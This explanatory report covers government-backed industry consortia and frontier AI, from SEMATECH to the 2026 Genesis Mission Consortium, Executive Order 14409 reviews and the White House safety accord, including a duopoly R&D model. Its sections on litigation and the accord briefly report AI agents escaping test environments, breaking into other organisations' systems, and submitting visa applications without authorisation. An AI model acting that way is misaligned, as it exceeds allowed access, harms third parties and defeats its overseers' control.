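# Government-backed industry consortia and their effects on safety culture and competition in frontier AI

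## What a government-backed consortium is

A government-backed consortium is a standing group of competing firms that does joint work with public money, legal protection, privileged access or official endorsement. The best-known American example is the research group SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"). Fourteen chip and computer companies founded it in 1987, two years after Japanese manufacturers took the lead in semiconductors, and the Defense Department soon agreed to pay part of its costs. In 1991 the Department of Energy joined a similar group for batteries.

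Since late 2025 the US government has been drawing frontier AI developers into arrangements that look related. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. In February 2026 the Department of Energy opened the Genesis Mission Consortium, a hub for using AI in science, and in September six companies signed a safety pledge at the White House. Supporters hope that rivals who work together will share what they know about dangers and feel less need to rush. Critics expect large companies to form a club that newcomers cannot join and to agree among themselves how little safety is enough. The dispute is about both competition and safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people in an organisation report, heed and act on danger when doing so means giving something up.

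The word "consortium" is used loosely. PCD&F's *Can R&D Consortia Increase the PCB Industry's Innovation Output*, a trade-magazine article on circuit boards, describes a consortium as a group of organisations that come together to achieve a common objective, a description broad enough to include a charity appeal. The definition above is narrower. "Standing" excludes a single deal or a summit. "Competing" excludes a manufacturer and its suppliers, who cooperate routinely. "Joint work" means that members produce something together, such as research, a test or a database of accidents, rather than only making the same promise.

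### Four forms of backing

Before Congress voted on SEMATECH, the Congressional Budget Office's *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for SEMATECH* set out two decisions for Congress: whether the government should take part, and in what form. The form deserves as much attention as the decision to take part, because each kind of backing affects something different.

Funding is the most visible form of government backing. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review by the auditing arm of Congress, the federal government expected to give SEMATECH $100 million a year for five years, while the member companies paid at least half of the annual budget. The funding also gave the government some influence. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, sat in on board meetings, and before it released funds in 1988 it made the group promise a detailed operating plan. In AI, much of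 the money goes from companies to the government effort instead. According to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026), eleven partners have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Looking only for subsidies would therefore miss the government's backing of these firms.

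Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, restricts agreements between rivals. A naked restraint is an agreement that only limits competition and serves no productive joint activity, such as two bakeries fixing the price of bread or one promising to stay out of the other's town. US courts condemn typical naked restraints without considering the bakers' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. If the same two bakeries buy an oven together because neither can afford one alone, the court asks whether customers end up with more or cheaper bread. Other kinds of benefit, such as fewer fires, are hard to count under this test.

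A company that loses a private antitrust suit can owe three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers may object even to a lawful joint project. Congress reduced that risk in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss for ventures that notify the government of their plans. Cooperation grew in the following years. *1988* (Updegrove, 1989) dates the first explosion of private consortia to 1988, and *The Consortium* (Gentsch, 1990) studies a trend towards more ventures of more kinds. It is hard to say how much of this the act caused, since fear of Japan was growing at the same time.

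Government involvement can also give companies a false sense of protection from antitrust law. In October 2026, President Trump named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, to lead a White House AI task force with the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The appointment doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law, but they may feel safer talking to rivals when an antitrust enforcer is helping to run the meeting. The Justice Department or private plaintiffs could still sue over those talks, because the enforcer's presence binds neither.

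Privileged access means information, facilities or customers that outsiders cannot reach on the same terms. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the consortium as a "single, coordinated access point" for its members and their resources, and the members include the national laboratories. Wilkinson noted that large research teams applying for a share of $293 million in Genesis funding had to include a private-sector partner. The partner did not have to be a consortium member, but a company that already meets the laboratories in working groups presumably has a head start in finding a team. Scientists who learn their methods on one company's model may also stay with it.

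The last form, public endorsement, is an official act that names particular firms as partners, signatories or trusted developers, whether or not money changes hands. It requires no statute or appropriation. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as collaborators, alongside IBM and the prize foundation XPRIZE. A later partner list from the department includes the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Tennessee Valley Authority. Customers can infer little about any one organization from a list that long, but they can infer more from a document with six signatures beside the President's.

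### Neighbouring arrangements

Of the arrangements that resemble a consortium, the cartel worries critics most, because it also brings rivals together. A cartel exists to carry out naked restraints, which are agreements that only limit competition, while a consortium produces something. The same group can do both, though, and the conversations can sound alike. GAO reported that SEMATECH's members discovered in their meetings that they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar faults. Engineers who learn this can stop duplicating each other's work, but sales managers who compared prices and agreed on them would be committing a crime.

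A standards body publishes common technical specifications, usually for outsiders as well as members. A research consortium can do this too, as SEMATECH did when it wrote industry-wide standards alongside its research, so the difference is one of emphasis. A self-regulatory body sets rules for its members' conduct and can punish or expel those who break them. Research groups seldom have or want that power.

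A national champion is a single firm that a government favours over its domestic rivals, so those rivals have reason to object. With a consortium, the objections come from whoever is left outside. A consortium also differs from a government contractor, which sells the state something the state has specified. In SEMATECH, for example, the companies decided what to work on, and Congress limited the Defense Department's power to change the research programme.

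### Four cases against the definition

SEMATECH meets every part of the definition. It had its own fabrication plant and a permanent organisation, and member companies lent it about 60 percent of its technical staff, typically for two years.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models. It is a permanent organization in which rival companies work together. Because its members fund it, it is an industry consortium rather than a government-backed one, which makes it a useful comparison. Any one of public funding, formal legal protection or privileged access to government testing would make it government-backed.

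The Genesis Mission Consortium qualifies as a government-backed consortium, with a reservation about whether its members will work together. By July 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2026), its members were the 17 national laboratories, five plants and sites of the nuclear weapons agency, and 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic organisations. An outside intermediary, TechWerx, runs it for the department. The companies mainly receive access and endorsement. The consortium plans working groups on AI model development, data standards, computing and robotics, in which staff from OpenAI and Google could work together. But each company could just as easily use the consortium only to deal with the department and never work with its rivals, which would make it a consortium in name only.

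The September 2026 pledge, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, fails the test. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) described its steps as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company is to adopt internal controls, bring in an independent auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. The signatories created no joint staff or budget. The government's support is almost entirely public endorsement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

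The pledge has since acquired a little more structure. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force met the six companies in early December and agreed deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards for technical safety controls. Regular meetings with a government body would meet the "standing" part of the definition, but the six companies are still doing similar work separately rather than jointly. If they began to write the standards together, or to pay for a common team of auditors, the pledge would become a government-backed consortium and the antitrust questions would become much more pressing.

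### What earlier consortia can show

One historical question is whether capability became concentrated among a consortium's members. A joint project can put its members ahead of the rest of the industry, but its results can also leak out through suppliers, job changes and published papers. Economists use the word "spillover" for the share of the benefit of one firm's research that reaches its rivals without payment. A second question is whether rivals began to share information they had previously kept to themselves.

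The remaining question is whether incumbents, the firms that already held a strong position in the market, became entrenched. Incumbents are entrenched when they become lastingly harder to displace, beyond what their better products explain. SEMATECH charged minimum dues of $1 million a year, and its members held about 80 percent of US chipmaking capacity. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the group and found that these companies had generally received slight benefits at most. That finding doesn't establish that outsiders lost their chance to compete, and two of the ten, Xilinx and Analog Devices, grew into large companies.

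SEMATECH's founders wanted to catch up with Japan, so its record provides almost no evidence on whether joint work makes firms more careful about safety. That evidence has to come from industries where firms cooperated because of accidents.

Even on competition, the historical evidence is thinner than the number of reports suggests, because three of them centre on the same case, SEMATECH. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, describes the consortium as America's "first large working example" of an industry-led partnership with government for commercial ends. Webre's later Congressional Budget Office study, *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, also starts from SEMATECH as the model, as does *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994), although the latter compares it with programmes in Japan, Europe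 and the United States. The private consortia that multiplied after 1988 are far more numerous, but on their own they cannot show what government backing adds.

Governments also did not choose at random which industries to support. Congress funded SEMATECH because American chipmakers were losing. Firms at a low point often recover somewhat even without help, which makes any programme started then look more effective than it is. Conversely, if officials step in only when an industry is past saving, a sound programme will look useless. Frontier AI fits neither case, since the American companies whose leaders signed the September pledge are ahead of their foreign rivals.

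SEMATECH's effect on the American chip industry is hard to isolate because no one can observe how the industry would have fared without it. During the consortium's work, its members also formed alliances abroad, IBM with Toshiba and Siemens, and Texas Instruments with Hitachi, so improvements in their technology have several possible causes. SEMATECH's goals also changed. Its founders set out to regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992, but this proved too hard, and the programme turned to generic technology and the equipment industry, where Grindley and colleagues found significant tangible results. Whether SEMATECH succeeded therefore depends on which of these aims is used to judge it.

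Accounts differ on who started the consortium. Nintil's *R&D consortia*, a blog review, quotes the economist Mariana Mazzucato's account, in which the federal government brought the manufacturers together. In GAO's chronology, the companies formed the group in August 1987 and Congress authorised the money in December. If the companies came first, some of the joint research might have gone ahead without a subsidy, and the government's backing would then have had a smaller effect than the consortium as a whole. But the companies may have organised in August because they expected the money, so the dates alone don't show whether they would have gone ahead without it.

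After watching the chip consortium SEMATECH for five years, GAO concluded that it was uncertain whether anyone could repeat the result elsewhere, or under what conditions. That is a good reason not to assume that a consortium will succeed or fail in AI because one did in another industry. It is more careful to identify the mechanism that produced a past result, work out what conditions it needed, and check whether AI meets them.

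SEMATECH shifted money towards its suppliers after a 1989 internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers, few enough orders to threaten those suppliers' survival. By 1991, about 48 percent of its budget supported external research. The shift probably happened because all the members depended on the same weak group of suppliers, and no chipmaker wanted to pay alone for improvements that would help its competitors just as much. The main supplier of AI chips, Nvidia, is not weak in this way, since it could afford the largest pledge to the Genesis consortium. The same reasoning may well apply, however, to methods of testing whether a model is dangerous. Every developer needs such methods, they are still immature, and a company that pays to improve them helps its rivals too. SEMATECH's experience with suppliers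 is therefore a better argument for joint work on safety testing than for joint work on chips.

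## What governments have given frontier AI developers

The US government has supported frontier AI developers mainly through access and endorsement. Subsidies are a small part of this support, and in the largest arrangement the companies themselves contribute. Nearly all of these arrangements date from 2026, and different offices run them, so a company can take part in one but not another. Microsoft, for example, has agreed to let the Commerce Department test its models before release, but it did not sign the September safety accord at the White House.

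### Money

The Genesis Mission Consortium dates from February 2026 and is part of the wider Genesis Mission, whose aims include building a national AI platform for science. More than a dozen federal agencies now take part in the mission.

In October, the White House announced $2.4 billion in pledges from the eleven partners. Wilkinson reported that AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, had promised $500 million, second only to Nvidia's pledge. The two chipmakers account for more than 60 percent of the total, and the other nine partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, account for the remaining $900 million or so.

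The computing credits that laboratories receive under these pledges are valued at the provider's own prices, so honouring a pledge probably costs a company less than the headline figure. The companies also gain users who may become paying customers when the credits run out.

Some public money does go to companies. According to Wilkinson, companies took part in more of the first 278 team awards under the $293 million Genesis funding call than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits did. That count doesn't show how much of the money reached frontier developers, since a company on a team could instead be a maker of laboratory instruments. Even if frontier developers had received all of it, the companies' pledges would still be about eight times as large.

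The usual complaint about research subsidies, that taxpayers pay for work the companies would have done anyway, is therefore weak here. A stronger complaint is that officials may find it harder to be strict with a company when their laboratories depend on its donated computing. By contrast, the chipmakers in SEMATECH depended on the Defense Department's money. South Korea also follows this more traditional arrangement, giving state-funded computing to developers it chose in a competition.

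### Legal protection

In law, the American companies have mostly gained freedom from new rules. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order sets up government reviews of powerful models, but under one clause, nothing in the section on those reviews authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

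The clause limits only how officials can read one section of the order. Congress or a state legislature could still require licences, and a later president could replace the order. For now, though, Congress is at an impasse and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, as Duball reported after the September accord. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, contrasts the order with the European Union's stricter AI Act, which imposes mandatory duties on providers of general-purpose AI and significant penalties for breaking them.

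Developers that are free from regulation can still be sued, and the order does not change that. OpenAI faces a class action in California over an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence for the company that ran them. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share offering that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The order also doesn't mention antitrust law, so rivals who meet under its programmes are still subject to the ordinary rules.

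### Access under Executive Order 14409

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, after inviting top AI executives. The final version gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system of early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws.

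Under the order, a developer that has almost finished such a model can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials test the model against classified benchmarks, using a threshold they also set. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, makes the decision after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.

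If the model passes the threshold, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Officials must protect confidentiality and intellectual property, and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

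The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which comes before any general release. A developer that goes through every stage could therefore wait more than a month to sell its model to the public. Levi and colleagues advise companies to plan for the delay.

The White House presented the resulting framework to developers in early August. The companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it from people familiar with the discussions. They say it covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a risk to national security, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security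 risk".

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. That makes the tests more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves less time to correct a serious problem, and by then the company has usually spent most of the development money. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and apparently restrict the developer's own employees from using it. Developers use unreleased models in their own research, so 30 days without the newest one could reduce a company's lead.

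Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Their developers avoid the delay but have no clear way to get the government's attention or approval. Even companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model.

The order sets no penalty for makers of closed models that stay out, but Levi and colleagues expect that companies outside the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and becoming trusted partners. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, goes further and calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That is wrong as a matter of law, because a developer that refuses the review can still release its model. Whether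 it is right in practice will depend on how many customers insist on a reviewed model. If only the Pentagon and a few agencies do, a developer can manage without their business, but if banks, hospitals and utilities follow, refusing the review would shut a company out of a large market.

A less conspicuous part of the order comes closer to creating a government-backed consortium. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Its job is to confirm that reported software flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent, and coordinate the search for flaws so that participants do not duplicate each other's scans. If rival developers supply models or engineers to this work, the clearinghouse meets every part of the definition. It would make software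 safer from attack by AI, but it was not designed to examine whether developers keep their own models under control.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

Developers can also have the government test their models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed CAISSI in 2026. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the center. It leads evaluations of the models' capabilities and security before their public release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed comparable agreements in August 2024 with the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

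Each agreement is between one company and the government. The companies do not test each other's models or work together, so the agreements do not form a consortium, even though they now cover most of the leading American developers, including all four founders of the Frontier Model Forum. The agreements do let government evaluators accumulate knowledge across companies. An evaluator who has seen five companies' models can notice a weakness they share, which none of the five could notice alone. Confidentiality terms of the kind that Executive Order 14409 requires would restrict how much of that knowledge the evaluator could pass on.

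Trump's June order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency to design the new review and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role, which left the center in an awkward position. In Britain a single body, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models before release, and participation is also voluntary. Levi and colleagues consider the British arrangement more institutionalised than the American one. A developer in the United States may face two sets of evaluators, one civilian and one from the intelligence agencies, with different questions and secrecy rules. That could help if each catches what the other misses, but it also gives a company some room to choose the evaluator it prefers.

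### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The clearest case of public endorsement is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a pledge of 29 September 2026. President Trump posted the text on Truth Social as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord's title doesn't refer to machines that surpass humans. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

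The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the text that the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. The sentence sounds like a platitude, but it settles something. The companies accept responsibility for themselves and none for one another. Each company then promises four layers of control:

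1. It monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities (in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry) and for poor alignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intend. It also makes sure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. It gives an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator to make the same check.
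4. It appoints an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them.

Large companies handle their accounts in a similar way. The finance department keeps the books, internal auditors check the department, an outside firm checks the company, and a board committee receives reports from all of them. But the outside firm checks the books against public accounting standards, whereas an AI auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

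The reference to models that break into systems follows recent incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own. Half of the signatories had therefore recently admitted failures of the kind they were promising to prevent, so the President's signature was not a reward for a good safety record.

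Mascellino also reports that, outside the four layers, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Common standards would let the auditors measure each company against something other than its own intentions. The text leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later turn the measures into law.

The companies have no legal duty to keep these promises. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is odd because the commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a false public promise about safety could count as deception. Such a case would be slow and uncertain, but existing law seems to offer nothing closer to enforcement.

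People close to the accord disagree about how much it settles. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start". Among outside observers, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said questions remained open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

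The accord has an American precedent. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before release. Neither the accord nor those commitments came with penalties, so the useful comparison is how much each lets outsiders check. Since September the accord has added dates, which give outsiders more to check.

### The task force and its deadlines

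The dates came from the White House task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models.

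At their meeting in early December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for auditors and minimum standards, along with three further commitments listed by Stan. Each company is to have an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. It should also "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027.

Most of these deadlines are easy to meet and easy to verify, such as having an auditor on 1 January. The auditor's next steps are much less certain because nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have nothing to audit in January. LaCasse adds in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

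LaCasse writes mainly about a British counterpart. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that accepted the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements about keeping AI safe, honest and under human control. King Charles III had invited the participants to Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and America, drafted the text. It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They give the signatories royal approval without any test, auditor or deadline, so they are closer to pure endorsement than the accord in Washington is.

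### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that an endorsement from one part of the government may not predict how the rest will treat a company. In February the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court in March.

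Seven months after the quarrel began, Trump and Amodei signed a four-point accord. Basu describes Amodei at that point as a "MAGA bogeyman", a hated figure among the President's supporters. The accord does not deal with military uses of AI, the subject of the dispute, so neither side had to give way on it. Nine days after the signing, the White House announced Anthropic's contribution to the Genesis consortium.

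Relations soon became strained again. The task force took its first action because of Anthropic, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force then told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December Anthropic agreed to the new deadlines with the same task force. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, had argued the Pentagon's side in the earlier dispute.

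The simplest explanation is that the Pentagon wanted a supplier that would accept its terms, while the White House wanted a safety accord that people would believe, and the accord would have been less believable without the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. Political loyalty was evidently not a condition for signing. Amodei signed alongside Brockman, who with his wife had given $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

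Companies may also join voluntary programmes because they are afraid to stay out. Every developer had seen what could happen to a company that refused the Pentagon, and the NSA, whose director decides which models are "covered", belongs to the same department. Supporters of the programmes could reply that fear of losing government business is a weak form of enforcement, and better than none. But the Pentagon used its leverage to loosen a company's restrictions on its own technology, so the same pressure can discourage caution as easily as encourage it.

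The main arrangements in December 2026 compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What developers give | What they receive | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission Consortium | AI tools and computing credits, $2.4 billion from 11 partners | Contact with national laboratories, new users, official recognition | Companies, laboratories, nonprofits and philanthropies; membership is still growing |
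| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of access to a model before its release to trusted partners | Government testing, a say in choosing trusted partners, possible advantages in winning contracts | Developers of closed models with advanced cyber capabilities; open-weight models appear to be outside |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Voluntary help in finding and repairing software flaws | Coordinated scanning and shared repairs | AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure |
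| CAISI testing agreements | Early versions of models | Evaluation by government specialists | Companies that sign individually, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight | The President's public endorsement and regular meetings on standards | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI) |
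| Dumfries House Principles | Acceptance of ten general principles | Public approval from King Charles III | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |

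## Whether joint research spreads capability or concentrates it

Rival companies that do research together may do more or less of it than they would separately, and the results may reach the whole industry or stay with the members. Economists have a standard model of how much research the companies will choose to do. The evidence on who gets to use the results is mostly historical, and the fullest record comes from the chip industry, where the Japanese and American governments paid for joint laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s.

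### A model of two rivals

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that sell the same product. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output, so each extra unit lowers the price for both. Each firm starts with a unit cost of A and can lower it through research. If firm i does x_i of research and its rival does x_j, firm i's unit cost becomes A − x_i − βx_j. The spillover, β, is the share of the benefit of the other's research that each firm gets for free, and it lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.2, that share is a fifth. Research costs γx²/2, so doubling it quadruples the cost.

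The firms choose their research first and their output second. It is easiest to solve the second step first. Given both firms' research, and with each firm taking the other's output as fixed, firm i will produce

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

and earn b·q_i² minus the cost of its research. The coefficient 2β − 1 gives the effect of the rival's research on firm i's sales. When β is below 1/2 the coefficient is negative, because the research helps the rival much more than it helps firm i, and the rival takes some of firm i's customers. When β is above 1/2, so much of the benefit leaks out that firm i sells more than before.

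Suppose first that each firm picks the amount of research that maximises its own profit. Setting the derivative of profit to zero, and using the fact that two identical firms will choose the same x, gives

(2/9b)(2 − β)[(a − A) + (1 + β)x] = γx

which rearranges to

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

Now suppose the firms set their research budgets together, to maximise their combined profit, and still compete for customers afterwards. Each firm then also counts what its research does to the other's sales. The factor 2 − β becomes (2 − β) + (2β − 1), which is 1 + β, and the answer changes to

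x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The only difference between the two formulas is that 1 + β has replaced 2 − β, and a larger factor means more research. Since 1 + β is larger than 2 − β only when β exceeds 1/2, cooperation raises research only if more than half of the benefit spills over. With a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, the numbers look like this:

| Spillover β | Research per firm, acting alone | Research per firm, in cooperation | Fall in unit cost, acting alone | Fall in unit cost, in cooperation |
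|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 3.16 | 5.63 |
| 1.0 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 8.00 |

At a low spillover (β = 0.2), the partners do about 40 percent less research than they would as rivals. Rivals do research partly to take each other's customers, which partners have no reason to do because it doesn't raise their combined profit. Customers lose, because costs fall by less and the two firms together sell 7.94 units instead of 8.77. At β = 0.8, the partners do nearly 80 percent more research than they would as rivals, because each now takes into account how its research benefits the other. They still do less than would be best for society, because neither firm takes into account what its customers gain.

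In this model, cooperating firms agree on budgets but don't open their laboratories to each other, so β doesn't change. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, distinguish this coordination from information sharing, which raises β. The bottom row of the table shows the effect of sharing all results. If two firms at β = 0.2 start doing this but still set their research budgets separately, each cuts its research from 2.63 to 1.43 because it can use the other's work. Unit costs then fall by 2.86 instead of 3.16, so full sharing makes the industry slightly less efficient. If the firms also set the budget together, costs fall by 8.00. Flamm and Wang report that the wider theoretical literature also finds that sharing with joint funding produces the most useful research.

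These results also depend on the firms competing once the research is finished. If they agreed on sales too, they would do still more research at β = 0.8 (3.78 each), but they would sell only 8.40 units, fewer than if they had never cooperated. This is one reason competition authorities worry that a research venture can be a cover for collusion.

Both firms in the model belong to the partnership, so the model does not cover firms outside it. The chip consortia left out many firms.

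### SEMATECH

SEMATECH's fourteen founding members included specialist chipmakers such as Intel, Micron and LSI Logic, and companies that made chips partly for their own computers, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), the consortium bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it and passed on what it learned, but did not design or sell chips. Members could spend as much as they liked on their own research. One of the consortium's first priorities was to shrink the lines etched on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns.

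Members did not trust each other at the start. William Spencer, who later chaired the consortium, recalled in a National Academies report that one company had told its engineer to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet."

SEMATECH's early rules encouraged spillovers among members and limited them to outsiders. A supplier that developed equipment with the consortium's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Members also had exclusive use of the consortium's knowledge for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a nominal fee. Non-members attacked the one-year rule, as did equipment makers, who were losing customers. SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991 and dropped the exclusive licences as well, but members kept the right to buy the new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. That was still a useful head start because each generation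 of chips lasted only a few years.

Small American chipmakers could join SEMATECH, but on poor terms. Each member owed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with chip sales of $20 million would have paid 5 percent of them, while one with sales of $3 billion would have paid half a percent. Executives at smaller firms, including Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin, Texas. These firms would probably also have had little say in the research. Foreign-owned companies could not join. SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, and Flamm and Wang record that it also turned away NEC that year, although NEC had a factory in the United States.

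SEMATECH quickly shifted its focus from production methods to its suppliers. Irwin and Klenow cite a trade-press estimate that about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991 went to projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million in 1989. Purchases of equipment for its own production lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990.

SEMATECH's support for equipment suppliers probably spread the benefits more widely, since an equipment maker wants to sell to everyone. Some members disliked it for much the same reason. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had abandoned advanced production processes to hand out cash to suppliers. A consortium can't easily help the whole industry and satisfy such members, because research that helps everyone gives a member little advantage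 over firms that pay nothing.

### What SEMATECH did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or the same research more cheaply. Under their commitment hypothesis, companies join to bind each other to pay for research with high spillovers, which none would pay for alone, and their total spending rises. Under the sharing hypothesis, companies join to stop duplicating each other's experiments, and their total spending falls.

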